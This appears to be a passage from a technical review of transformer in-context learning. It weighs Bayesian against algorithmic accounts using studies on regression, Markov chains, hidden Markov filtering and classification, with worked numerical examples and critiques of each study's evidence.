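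The model first copied the label of the matching image in the prompt. It later switched to a hybrid strategy, recalling the right label from memory but needing that label to appear somewhere in the prompt. The two strategies shared the second layer, and only the first layer changed its role in the switch. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second-layer weights at earlier stages of training with those from the end, the model behaved the same at almost every stage.

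The strategies compete for control of the output, but they also help each other. Copying emerged quickly only because the strategy that eventually replaced it was already developing more slowly. This challenges the idea of two separate predictors with separate complexity penalties, since a network that has learned one may already have most of the parts for the other. But nobody has shown the same sharing in regression. When Singh and colleagues made the image to be labelled identical to its match in the prompt, the later strategy lost its advantage and copying persisted.

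### Does a simplicity prior rescue the Bayesian account?

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that we should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, not whether it is. Even with a finite list of training tasks, ridge regression can be the rational choice for a long time if a learner starts with a preference for simple predictors and uses its data inefficiently. Carroll and colleagues apply the label "non-Bayesian" to the training rather than the predictions. They describe a model that never switches from ridge regression to memorizing as a case of "non-Bayesian pre-training", because a Bayesian learner would eventually have switched.

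A preference for simplicity explains less than it seems to. In Raventós and colleagues' standard case, there are 32,768 tasks in eight dimensions. Over a prompt of 16 examples, not knowing the task's weights w adds about 22 bits to the ridge predictor's log loss. It adds at most 15 bits to the memorizing predictor's, because 15 bits are enough to pick out one of 32,768 tasks. Memorizing therefore lowers the loss by about 7 bits per prompt. Storing the list of tasks takes about 4.2 million bits, if each of its 262,144 numbers takes 16 bits. For an ideal Bayesian with a plain simplicity prior, the lower loss would have made up for the storage after about 600,000 prompts, and the models saw 128 million.

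So a plain simplicity prior predicts that these models should have memorized their tasks within the first one per cent of training. In Wurgaft and colleagues' account, they stay ridge-like mainly because of the discount on evidence, which is set by α. Their tests support this, since without α the formula switched to memorizing much too quickly.

The discount has some independent support, because power-law learning curves are common in neural networks. But Wurgaft and colleagues chose α, β and γ to match the same kind of predictions the theory is meant to explain. The case for the theory would be much stronger if they had measured α from the loss curves instead and the formula had still worked. In three of the classification settings, they also had to multiply the estimated complexity of the generalizing predictor by five to get a good fit. Calling the behaviour rational then means little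 more than that some prior and some rate of learning would produce it. The formula still constrains the predictions, because the same three numbers have to fit many list lengths and training times at once.

The mixture also isn't fully Bayesian when the model reads a prompt, because the weight p depends only on N and M and so is the same for every prompt. Suppose a statistician thinks a task is equally likely to come from the list 0.5, 1 and −1 or from N(0, 1), and then sees the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with σ² = 0.25. These pairs are about 2,000 times as likely under N(0, 1), so the statistician would estimate w as almost exactly 1.90, the ridge value. The formula with p = 0.5 gives 1.45. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula only on training tasks and leave new tasks to future work.

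The formula also doesn't describe the steps inside the network. Wurgaft and colleagues say they don't explain how a network weights the two predictors. A network with p = 0.5 might compute both estimates of w and average them, or run a single procedure whose output falls halfway between them. The formula would fit both networks equally well.

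## Do the learned predictors survive a change in the inputs?

Ordinary transformers trained on regression mostly lose accuracy, often badly, when the inputs or outputs in a test prompt differ in size or direction from those in training. Nearly all the experiments so far tested models on familiar kinds of prompt, or changed only the tasks and drew the new ones from the same wide distribution. On such prompts, a network that runs a general method and one that has only fitted the answers over its training range can predict equally well. Unfamiliar prompts should distinguish the two, because the least-squares formula works for any data.

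### What the known methods would do

Some textbook methods also fail when the data change, so it matters which changes break which method. Suppose d = 1, the true w is 1, the outputs have no noise, and the prompt has inputs 1 and 2. Least squares recovers w exactly however the data are rescaled. The table gives the share of w that two other methods recover:

| Change | Sum of x² | Ridge, penalty 0.25 | Gradient descent, 5 steps of 0.1 |
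|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Inputs halved | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Inputs doubled | 20 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| Inputs tripled | 45 | 0.99 | 526 |
| w ten times as large | 5 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Gradient descent with a fixed step size, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, overshoots when the inputs are large. With one-dimensional inputs, a step of 0.1 stops converging once the sum of x² reaches 20. In d dimensions, the step size has to stay below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. A network with a step size stored in its weights would therefore fail on large inputs even if it ran gradient descent perfectly. The single trained layer of linear attention has a similar weakness.

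The last row of the table shows that rescaling the task does not change the relative error. Ridge regression and gradient descent from zero both give estimates that are linear in the outputs, so making the outputs ten times as large makes the error ten times as large and the squared error a hundred times as large.

Ridge regression copes with unfamiliar inputs because, as long as the inputs don't depend on w, the posterior over w depends only on the prior and on the probability of each output given its input. An exact Bayes-optimal predictor therefore depends on its prior over tasks and its noise variance σ², but not on the distribution of inputs in training. It does badly when the noise level changes, or when the true w lies where the prior put little or no probability.

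### New directions

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested changes of both kinds. They trained 12-layer transformers on noise-free prompts of 40 examples with d = 20, but confined every input to a random ten-dimensional subspace. They tested the models on inputs from that subspace, from the ten-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it, and from the whole space.

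The transformer did well on the familiar subspace and much worse outside it, and its error rose steadily as the researchers mixed more of the unfamiliar directions into the inputs. Least squares works equally well in either subspace, where it needs only ten examples to be exact. Even on familiar prompts with more examples than dimensions, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares. This gap matters less than its size suggests, because an exact method has an error close to zero on noise-free data, and the ridge baseline had the same shortfall.

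An exact ridge predictor would not fail on the new inputs, so this result counts against both accounts if they are meant to hold for every prompt. But the test is harsh on the algorithmic account, because a network could contain a perfect least-squares routine and still fail if that routine received scrambled inputs. The network's first linear map turns each input into 256 numbers, and training barely constrains how that map handles the ten missing directions. Hill and colleagues also found that the transformer doesn't simply ignore the unfamiliar part of each input, since its error differed from that of least squares on inputs with that part removed.

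In a second experiment, Hill and colleagues left the inputs unchanged and confined the weight vectors w to a ten-dimensional subspace. The results looked almost the same, and the researchers draw the same conclusion from both experiments. But the two are very different for the Bayesian account, because the second changes the prior.

A Bayesian who is certain that w lies in the familiar subspace must treat the effect of any other w as noise. After 40 examples with w in the unfamiliar subspace, the best fit within the familiar one captures only chance correlations. Its expected squared error is about 13.4, compared with 10 for always predicting 0. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks should therefore fail this test completely.

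Other results from the same experiment also fit the Bayesian account. When Hill and colleagues trained models with w restricted to a subspace of 5, 10 or 15 dimensions, the error on familiar tasks levelled off after about that many examples. Least squares would need 20, so the models had learned to use the restriction. The weights implied by one model's predictions had an average length of 0.35 within the familiar subspace and 0.04 outside it. But the study's Bayesian baseline used a prior that covers all 20 dimensions equally, which doesn't match the tasks these models were trained on. Their doing worse than that baseline is therefore little evidence about whether they are Bayesian.

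### New noise levels and input sizes

Hill and colleagues also trained a transformer on noisy outputs and tested it on noiseless ones. It performed like ridge regression and worse than both least squares and a transformer trained without noise. An exact ridge predictor with a fixed σ² would share this failure too, because it shrinks its estimate to allow for noise that is no longer there.

The scaling test gave evidence against the Bayesian account. Hill and colleagues multiplied all the inputs by a factor between 0.5 and 10 and measured the error at the end of the prompt. The error of least squares and ridge regression barely changed, while the transformer's error grew rapidly as the factor moved away from 1. Training on inputs at one, two and three times the normal size substantially reduced this growth in error.

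As the table above shows, gradient descent with a fixed step size would also fail on large inputs, so this test can't rule it out. The test does show that the network doesn't compute the ridge formula for all inputs.

### A pattern that marks familiar prompts

Hill and colleagues looked for a sign of these failures inside the network. For each prompt, they collected the residual-stream vectors at every x, just before the final readout, and calculated the directions along which these vectors vary most. On familiar prompts, nearly the same two directions accounted for most of the variation every time, a stable pattern they call a spectral signature. On unfamiliar prompts, the variation was spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt.

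To measure how reliable the signature is, they fitted a normal distribution to it on familiar prompts and counted how many further prompts fell within the distribution's 95 per cent region. For a model trained on the restricted inputs, 94 per cent of familiar prompts fell within it, compared with 19 per cent of prompts from the unfamiliar subspace. For a model trained on the whole space, the figures were 91 and 93 per cent, as expected when neither kind of prompt is new. A stronger signature also went with a lower error.

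The signature looks useful as a warning that a prompt is out of range, but it doesn't identify an algorithm. By the last layer, a network that works well needs to hold little more than its prediction, which is a single number. Its vectors would then vary along a few fixed directions whichever algorithm had produced that number.

### How precise are the predictions?

Least squares is also a numerical problem, and numerical analysts expect a solver to be as accurate as the computer's arithmetic allows on any reasonable input. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested transformers against that standard in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. In the 32-bit arithmetic they used, the standard is a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴.

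They trained standard transformers with up to 64 layers on noise-free prompts with 20 examples in five dimensions. At first, the error fell faster per added layer than per step of gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues had found. But it then levelled off near 10⁻⁸, with very little difference between 32 and 64 layers, while gradient descent reached an error almost a million times lower.

A squared error of 10⁻⁸ is a typical error of 0.0001, which would be negligible next to noise with σ² = 0.25. The floor matters little for prediction, but it matters more for the claim that each layer performs another step of an iterative method, because more steps of gradient descent or Newton's iteration should keep lowering the error until rounding limits it.

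The rescaling test in the same study is more informative. Liu and colleagues fixed the largest singular value of X at 5 and the smallest at 1, so the eigenvalues of XᵀX range from 1 to 25 and gradient descent converges with any step size below 0.08. They trained a 12-layer transformer on these prompts, then made the entries of w larger, which also made the outputs larger but left the input distribution unchanged.

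Gradient descent still converged to an error of the same order of magnitude. When the scale was ten times larger, the transformer's squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. If its estimates were linear in the outputs, the error would have risen by a factor of only 100, so neither a fixed step size nor a fixed ridge penalty can explain the result. The prior can't explain it either, because twenty exact examples determine the five weights, which makes the posterior mean under any normal prior that covers all five dimensions equal to the true w.

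Liu and colleagues did much better with an architecture called BaseConv, which replaces attention with convolutions and multiplies the results entry by entry. They gave a three-layer BaseConv model the examples and a current estimate of w, and trained it to output the gradient of the squared error. An ordinary program then took the gradient descent step and called the model again, repeating until the procedure converged. This reached a squared error of about 10⁻¹², roughly 100,000 times lower than that of their best transformers. The error also grew 10,000 times less on the rescaled prompts.

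But the BaseConv model had a much easier task than the transformers, which had to go from the examples to the answer in one forward pass. When Liu and colleagues trained BaseConv models on that harder task, they did no better than transformers, and the largest were 100 times worse. The gap therefore reflects the training target as well as the architecture.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are data changed deliberately to force a particular wrong prediction. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) used them to compare predictors in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. They reasoned that if two predictors work the same way, an attack designed for one should lead the other to the same wrong answer.

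In the running example, the pairs are (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8), and the attacker may change the second output to make the prediction at x = 1 equal 5. One gradient step of size 0.1 predicts 0.1 × (1.2 + 2y), where y is the altered output, so the attacker sets y = 24.4. Least squares predicts 10 on the same altered prompt. An attack designed for least squares sets y = 11.9, and ridge regression then predicts 4.76, close to the target. Attacks therefore transfer between least squares and ridge regression, but not between least squares and a single gradient step.

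Anwar and colleagues used noise-free prompts with d = 20. Attacks designed for one gradient step worked almost perfectly on trained layers of linear attention. On GPT-2-style transformers, they raised the error but missed the target value at every depth tested, which is good evidence that these models don't take a single gradient step. Attacks designed for least squares had similar effects on some transformers but not on others. Attacks designed for the transformers made them disagree with least squares much more, and the disagreement grew as the target moved further from the true answer.

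The attacks on outputs alone may be the most informative. Least squares, ridge regression and fixed-step gradient descent are all linear in the outputs, so an attacker can almost always make them give any prediction by changing one output. The attacker generally had to change several to do the same to an eight-layer transformer. Unless the search missed attacks that change only one output, the transformer does not run any of these methods on such prompts.

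Attacks transferred well between transformers with three or six layers but increasingly poorly between larger ones, even when two models differed only in their random seeds and did equally well on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger models trained in the same way may learn different algorithms, but they acknowledge that their evidence is about outputs and that the models might run the same algorithm with different parameters.

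This weakens the comparison with least squares. If two transformers also disagree with each other on extreme prompts, their disagreement with least squares there is not particular evidence that transformers use a different method. The more natural reading is that training determines what a large model does on familiar prompts, while its behavior on other prompts depends on chance. Anwar and colleagues found that further training on attacked prompts made transformers much more robust, often with little loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. So models can behave almost identically on familiar prompts and very differently on others.

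### Would a real algorithm fail too?

A defender of the algorithmic account can reply that a network may run gradient descent or ridge regression with limited precision, or with settings tuned to familiar data. A step size tuned to familiar data would explain the trouble with large inputs but not with rescaled outputs, because rescaling the outputs doesn't change the inputs or the range of safe step sizes.

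A better reply is that transformers compute with limited precision. Every method in question has to multiply numbers from the prompt, and softmax attention can't do that exactly. Liu and colleagues proved that a single one-headed layer can't square its inputs for all values. When they trained small transformers on separate operations, two layers reached a squared error of 10⁻⁸ on copying and on linear maps, but eight layers reached only 10⁻⁶ on multiplication. A network that approximates multiplication over the range it saw in training need not be accurate outside it. GPT-2-style models also normalize the last vector before the readout, which puts a fixed limit on the size of any prediction, so they must fail when the correct output is large enough, whatever their layers compute.

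The best evidence for this reply comes from a model that learned gradient descent directly. Liu and colleagues trained a three-layer network with linear attention on the same gradient task as BaseConv, and on familiar data it was accurate almost to the limit of numerical precision. When they applied it repeatedly to rescaled tasks, it diverged once the scale exceeded 4. Outside the training range, its error was about as large as the ordinary transformer's.

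A likely reason is that three layers of linear attention compute a polynomial of degree up to 27, while the gradient needs only degree 3. Training leaves small errors in the unnecessary terms. A stray term such as 10⁻⁷t⁹ is negligible when t is 1 but equals 100 when t is 10. This network carries out gradient steps on familiar data by any reasonable standard, but it still fails the test. A failure on unfamiliar data therefore can't show that a network runs no algorithm on familiar data.

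However, if the algorithm holds only over the training range, the claim that a network "implements gradient descent" no longer lets us predict what the network will do with new data, which is what made it stronger than a claim about matching predictions. The Bayesian account loses less, because in its amortized version a network learns to approximate the posterior mean for the kinds of prompt it trained on. This account also correctly predicts the failures on tasks outside the prior and on a changed noise level. It makes no prediction about inputs of unfamiliar size, which exact Bayesian inference would handle without trouble but the trained networks do not.

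## What do Markov chains and other prediction tasks show?

Researchers have traced the circuits that produce predictions in a small transformer trained on Markov chains, and each circuit approximates a different Bayesian predictor. Nobody has done this as fully for regression in ordinary transformers. Markov chains are easier to study because the input consists of a few distinct symbols, so one can see directly which earlier symbols each attention layer uses.

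### Counting pairs

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between a fixed set of states, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The transition matrix lists these probabilities. It defines the chain and plays the same role as w in regression. The model sees a sequence of states but not the matrix, and has to predict the next state.

Take a chain with the states A, B and C and the sequence

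A B A C A B A B B A.

The current state is A, so the useful evidence is what followed A earlier: B three times and C once. Suppose the prior treats every set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The posterior mean for a next state j is then

(c_j + 1) / (N + k),

where c_j counts how often j followed the current state, N is the sum of these counts and k is the number of states. This gives 1/7 for A, 4/7 for B and 2/7 for C. The added 1 comes from the prior and works much like the ridge penalty, since it pulls the estimate towards equal probabilities when there is little evidence. A predictor that counted single states instead of pairs would give A the highest probability, 6/13, although A has never followed A.

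Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on this task, with a new chain of two or three states for each sequence. The models first predicted all states equally, then used counts of single states, and then switched abruptly to counting pairs, which brought them close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. The easier method of counting single states seems to delay learning to count pairs. When the researchers changed the chains so that single-state counts carried no information, the models learned to count pairs sooner, even when tested on the original chains.

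### Four reference predictors

Those models had nothing to memorize, because every sequence came from a new chain. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on a finite list of chains. They found four kinds of behaviour, which differ in whether the model retrieves stored chains or infers a new one, and in whether it uses single states or pairs of states.

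*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy, looks for the circuit behind each of the four. Gibson and colleagues drew M chains with 10 states each and trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 256 states from those chains. Each layer has one attention head and a feed-forward network, and each token is a vector of 64 numbers. They compared the model's predictions with four Bayesian predictors:

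| Reference predictor | Evidence from the prompt | Prediction for the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing, single states | how often each state occurs | those frequencies, whatever the current state |
| Generalizing, pairs | what followed the current state | the pair-counting formula above |
| Memorizing, single states | how often each state occurs | average over the stored chains that fit these frequencies |
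| Memorizing, pairs | all the observed pairs | average over the stored chains that fit these pairs |

The memorizing predictors work like the one for regression. Suppose the list contains two chains that differ only in what follows A. The first moves from A to A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the second with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The observed moves from A (three to B, one to C) have probability 0.7³ × 0.2 = 0.0686 under the first chain and 0.2³ × 0.6 = 0.0048 under the second. Ignoring the first state of the sequence, the chains get weights of 0.93 and 0.07, so the predicted probability of B is 0.67, compared with 0.57 from pair counting.

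Memorizing also needs less evidence. With 128 chains, the pair-based memorizing predictor is close to its best accuracy after about 100 states, while pair counting needs about 10,000 states to reach comparable accuracy.

Early in training, the transformer is closest to the single-state generalizing predictor for every number of chains M. When M is small, it then moves to single-state memorizing and gradually to pair-based memorizing. When M is large, it switches abruptly to pair counting. At intermediate M, it counts pairs for a while and later memorizes, which is the same transient generalization seen in regression.

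Park and colleagues describe the start differently, as retrieval, then inference, then a slow return to retrieval. The disagreement may be minor, because with many chains both single-state predictors give all states nearly equal probabilities and are hard to tell apart.

### Tracing the circuits

Gibson and colleagues treated the transformer as a graph whose nodes are the input, the parts of the two layers and the final readout. Its 23 edges carry the output of one part to another. They ran the network on a batch of 512 sequences and recorded the vector passing along each edge. Then they replaced the vector on one edge with its average over the batch, which removes information specific to each sequence, and measured how much the predictions changed.

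They kept the most important edges, disabled all the others together and tested whether the remaining network still made similar predictions. It did, after they added or removed an edge or two in three of the four circuits. Unlike the probes on regression models, this test shows which connections the model uses.

In the single-state circuits, the first attention layer averages over all the states so far, which gives their frequencies. In the generalizing circuit, the first feed-forward network turns these frequencies into a prediction and ignores the current state. In the memorizing circuit, both feed-forward networks combine the frequencies with the current state to retrieve the right stored probabilities.

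The pair-counting circuit is a statistical induction head, as in Edelman and colleagues' models. An induction head is a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and retrieves what came next. In the example sequence, it works like this:

1. The first attention layer gives every position a copy of the state before it.
2. At the final A, the second attention layer looks for positions whose stored copy is A. These are positions 2, 4, 6 and 8, which hold B, C, B and B.
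3. The average over these positions is 3/4 B and 1/4 C, and the last feed-forward network converts it into a prediction.

The pair-based memorizing circuit starts with the same copying step but then does something else. The first feed-forward network encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ. The second attention layer pools these vectors by averaging them over the whole sequence, without looking for matches. The second feed-forward network, ψ, decodes the average together with the current state sₙ:

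φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ).

Pooling suits this task because the log-probability of a sequence under a stored chain is a sum over its pairs. An average of suitable pair vectors therefore gives the log-probability under each chain, apart from the factor n. The pair encoding λ has to be non-linear. If it were a sum of one vector for the earlier state and one for the later state, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs, so ABABABAB… and AABBAABB… would give the same result.

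When Gibson and colleagues took φ from a sequence generated by one chain and put it into the forward pass for a sequence from another, the model predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities. Linear probes also suggested that φ holds the posterior over the stored chains rather than the pair frequencies.

The memorizing circuit was traced in a model trained on 32 chains. Models trained on 64 and 128 chains needed many more edges to keep their accuracy, although swapping φ still worked. The sparse circuit is therefore a good description of how a model memorizes a short list of chains, but only a partial one for longer lists.

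### One predictor, two circuits

On this task, the Bayesian and algorithmic accounts are both correct, because one describes a circuit's output and the other describes the steps that produce it. The memorizing circuit encodes, pools and decodes, and its output is approximately a posterior-weighted average over stored chains. The induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them, which gives approximately the Bayes-optimal prediction for new chains.

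A network's circuit design and the predictor it approximates don't determine each other. Gibson and colleagues also built a reduced network that can only encode, pool and decode, so it can't form an induction head. Trained on enough chains, it still learned to predict like the pair-counting formula if φ had at least about 100 entries, one for each possible pair of the 10 states. The same circuit design can therefore approximate either the memorizing or the generalizing predictor.

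### Two thresholds in the number of chains

The lower threshold is about 94 chains. Below it, the model never forms an induction head, and above it, the model forms one at some point in training. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on the same 94 chains with different random seeds, some formed an induction head early and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

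They attribute this threshold to competition between circuits. The time to form an induction head hardly depends on M, while memorizing takes longer as the list grows. The circuit that predicts better early on gets more weight in the output and therefore larger updates, and the other's updates shrink.

Two interventions support this explanation. One slowed the learning of the induction head by rescaling its gradients, without changing the forward pass, and the threshold roughly doubled. The other sped up memorizing by giving the second feed-forward network an input identifying the sequence's chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold. Rescaling the gradients is the cleaner test because it leaves the loss and complexity of both solutions unchanged. The trade-off between loss and complexity proposed to explain regression wouldn't by itself predict that the threshold moves.

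A simplified, attention-only model explains why the induction head appears so suddenly. While the model is still counting single states, two slight regularities in the data push it towards the induction head. One is that a random chain is a little more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps before, so attending to the previous state helps slightly. The loss falls gently at first, then steeply once the two attention layers begin to reinforce each other. Gibson and colleagues removed this regularity from the data and found, as their theory predicts, that attention to the previous state then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

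The estimated upper threshold is about 7,000 chains, above which the model would keep counting pairs however long it trained. The estimate comes from the time between when pair counting appeared and when the training loss fell below what pair counting can achieve. This time grew roughly as (7,000 − M)⁻², where M is the number of chains. Ignoring a small correction in the fit, it would be 36 times as long for 6,000 chains as for 1,000.

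They attribute the upper threshold to limited storage. In the reduced network, the equivalent threshold grew roughly exponentially with the number of entries in φ, up to about 100, and fell tenfold when they removed a hidden layer from the decoder. Adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed it. The difficulty therefore seems to be in turning φ back into the right transition probabilities, not in recognizing the chain.

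This would reconcile the two positions on regression, because models between the thresholds would eventually memorize and models above both never would. But the upper threshold is based on extrapolation, and Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss of models above it keeps falling slowly.

### How exact are the posteriors?

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, tests whether transformers reproduce posteriors that can be calculated exactly. Each prompt contains a new problem, so recalling training problems doesn't help.

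In one task, elimination, each prompt gives the pairs of a hidden one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols, one at a time. After 12 pairs, 8 outputs remain possible for a new input, each with probability 1/8, so the Bayes-optimal prediction has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

The other main task is filtering in a hidden Markov model. A chain with five hidden states emits a visible symbol at each step, and the prompt gives the transition probabilities T and emission probabilities E. The posterior over hidden states follows a recursion:

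αₜ(s) ∝ E(oₜ | s) Σ T(s | s′) αₜ₋₁(s′).

The sum moves the previous beliefs αₜ₋₁ forward one step of the chain, and the factor E(oₜ | s) then reweights each state by its probability of emitting the new symbol oₜ.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the entropy of the model's predictions with the exact entropy at every position:

| Test | Average error in bits |
|---|---|
| Elimination | 0.003 |
| Filtering, 20 steps as in training | 0.000075 |
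| Filtering, 30 steps | 0.0125 |
| Filtering, 50 steps | 0.029 |
| Filtering, in a comparison of architectures | 0.049 |

Their abstract gives an accuracy of 0.001 to 0.0001 bits, which only filtering at the training length achieves. The error in the comparison of architectures is about 650 times larger. They attribute the difference to a smaller model, but both models have about 2.7 million weights, so the accuracy probably depends a lot on the details of training. In that comparison, Mamba, which carries a running state instead of using attention, had a filtering error of 0.024 bits, lower than the transformer's.

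Two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ, for example if one spreads its probability over the wrong eight symbols. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions and found small differences on both tasks. In linear regression with d = 3, σ² = 0.25 and six examples, the predictions were close but clearly not exact. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact prediction was 0.034 nats, about what results from shifting a normal distribution by a quarter of its standard deviation.

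Their evidence about the network's internals is mostly geometric. In the elimination model, the first layer's keys for different symbols are nearly perpendicular, so the network can address each symbol separately. In deeper layers, queries align increasingly with the keys of symbols that are still possible. The attention outputs lie along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the exact posterior. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold.

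These patterns are consistent with step-by-step elimination, but they don't establish it. For a new input, the entropy depends only on how many pairs the prompt has revealed, so a curve ordered by entropy is also ordered by position. The keys have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.052, compared with a reported 0.082 for random vectors. But random vectors with independent normal entries in 192 dimensions should average about 0.058, so the difference would be much smaller. Removing a layer shows that the network needs it, but doesn't show what the layer computes.

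The results on longer sequences are better evidence of a general method. The model's error grew smoothly beyond 20 steps, whereas a model that had only fitted 20-step sequences could have failed abruptly. But its nine layers can't carry out 50 updates one after another, so the network must combine several updates at once or rely mainly on recent symbols. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that the function from input to output matches Bayesian inference, and their evidence for that is good.

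### Likelihood-ratio tests

Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, studied a classification problem where the best decision rule changes from prompt to prompt. Each prompt contains labelled points from two normal distributions and a new point to classify. With equally common classes, the best rule compares the probability of the new point x under each distribution, which is a likelihood-ratio test. They used two kinds of task:

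- In the shifted-mean task, the classes have means k + μ and k − μ. The log of the ratio is proportional to μ·(x − k), so the boundary is a flat plane, but the model has to infer both μ and k from the examples.
- In the variance task, both means are zero and the classes differ only in spread. The log of the ratio depends on x only through its squared length |x|².

Trained two-layer transformers reached 83.0 per cent accuracy on the variance task, compared with 84.0 per cent for a reference that knows the true distributions. On the shifted-mean task they reached 78.3 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent for the reference. These gaps overstate the distance from Bayes-optimal prediction, because the reference doesn't have to estimate anything from the examples. The variance task has only two unknown numbers, while the shifted-mean task has two unknown vectors, so some of its larger gap may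 be unavoidable. When Chaudhry and Gadkari tested shifts much larger than those in training, the correlation between the model's output and the log-likelihood ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57, which is consistent with the range limits found in regression.

The two tasks also look different inside the network. On the shifted-mean task, some first-layer attention heads write in the direction of the final decision, and a readout from an intermediate layer is partly correct. On the variance task, the readout is uninformative until the last layer. Chaudhry and Gadkari suggest that the model adds up votes from several heads on the first task and computes squared lengths before deciding on the second. They describe this evidence as correlational because they didn't intervene on the heads.

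### Inference refined layer by layer

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, return to linear regression and ask when several layers can infer w better than one. In their theory, each layer can extract only a few averages over the examples. A single layer has to choose all its averages in advance, whereas a deep network can choose later ones based on earlier results. For a fair comparison, they give both the same total number of averages.

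For a normal prior, waiting has no benefit because the remaining uncertainty depends on what the network measures, not on the outcome. Similarly, the posterior variance in the running example, 0.25/5.25, depends on the inputs but not the outputs. Raj and Reddy trained deep and single-layer networks on a normal prior, and the two had about the same loss.

They then built a prior where earlier results do matter. It has 256 possible weight vectors, arranged as the leaves of a binary tree with eight levels of branching. Each of the 255 branching points has its own coordinate, and a weight vector is non-zero only at the points on its path from the root. The sign of each non-zero entry shows which way the path turns at that point. An adaptive network can measure the coordinate at the root, use its sign to choose the next coordinate, and continue down the tree.

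A single layer can instead add up all the coordinates on a level, since only one is non-zero, but this also adds up their noise. For the amount of noise they used, Raj and Reddy calculate that this method can follow the path for about 2.8 levels, compared with 5.6 for the adaptive method.

The trained deep networks beat the best single-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could find by numerical search. To test whether the networks choose later measurements based on earlier results, Raj and Reddy recorded the keys that a network computed for one weight vector and inserted them while it processed examples from another. The loss rose sharply when the two weight vectors' paths separated near the root and they inserted the keys in an early layer. It barely changed when the paths were nearly the same or they inserted the keys in a late layer.

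The main experiments use a specially designed form of linear attention, but depth also helped in conventional linear and softmax attention. This is causal evidence that successive layers narrow down w, as a Bayesian would, through a definite sequence of steps. The deep networks still had a higher loss than the simple adaptive strategy, and Raj and Reddy ruled out short prompts and weak feed-forward networks as the cause.

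## Which experiments can tell the two accounts apart?

An experiment can separate the two accounts only if they predict different results, and most published comparisons of predictions don't meet this condition. Tests of a model's outputs can identify the prior those outputs reflect and rule out methods such as ridge regression or gradient descent. To find the steps that produce the outputs, researchers have to examine and change the network's internals, which they have rarely done with regression models.

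Work on the algorithmic account tends not to settle whether transformers' predictions are Bayes-optimal. For example, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) points out that results on gradient descent in linear attention show that transformers can implement a learning algorithm, but don't test whether the inference is quantitatively Bayesian.

### Equal predictions from different posteriors

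In the two-dimensional example of Aswadi and colleagues, described in the first section, the normal and spike-and-slab priors give posteriors with different shapes but the same mean, (0.5, 0.5). A network that matches the mean prediction could be approximating either posterior, so the match alone establishes little.

Comparing whole predictive distributions would catch this case, but not every case. Suppose one statistician knows that a coin is fair, and another considers every bias equally likely. Both have the same predictive distribution for the first toss, with a 1/2 probability of heads. After seeing one head, the first still gives heads a probability of 1/2 but the second gives 2/3, so their responses to new data reveal their different beliefs.

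### Reading a prior off the model's own continuations

Aswadi and colleagues use this fact in a method from Bayesian statistics called predictive Monte Carlo, in which the model itself supplies the new data. For regression, it works as follows:

1. Start with the examples in the prompt, or with none.
2. Draw a new x from N(0, I) and sample a y from the distribution that the model predicts for it.
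3. Add this pair to the prompt and repeat, here for 56 steps.
4. Fit w to all the pairs by least squares.
5. Go back to the original prompt and repeat the procedure many times.

The fitted vectors are approximate samples from the model's implicit posterior over w, or from its implicit prior if the prompt was empty. The researchers used 100 continuations for each prompt and 3,000 for the prior.

The running example shows why this works. After the pairs (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8), the exact posterior has mean 0.914 and standard deviation 0.22. Suppose an ideal model samples y = 1.5 at x = 1 and treats (1, 1.5) as a third example. Its estimate of w rises to 6.3/6.25 = 1.008. Later samples move the estimate less and less until it settles. Different continuations settle at different values, and those values are distributed exactly according to the posterior.

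Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, had made the same argument for sequence models in general and traced it to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of the observations. De Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden parameter and then drawn each observation independently given that parameter. A model whose own sequences are exchangeable therefore makes Bayesian predictions under some prior, whatever computation it uses.

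Sampling requires a model that outputs a distribution. Aswadi and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with log loss to assign probabilities to 256 intervals of y. They used d = 8, σ² = 0.25 and lists of 1 to 65,536 training tasks. With eight tasks, the prior recovered from the model matched the list of tasks. After eight examples from one of those tasks, the recovered posterior closely matched that of the memorizing predictor. With longer lists, the posterior moved towards that of the generalizing predictor. With 32 tasks, the model generalized temporarily during training.

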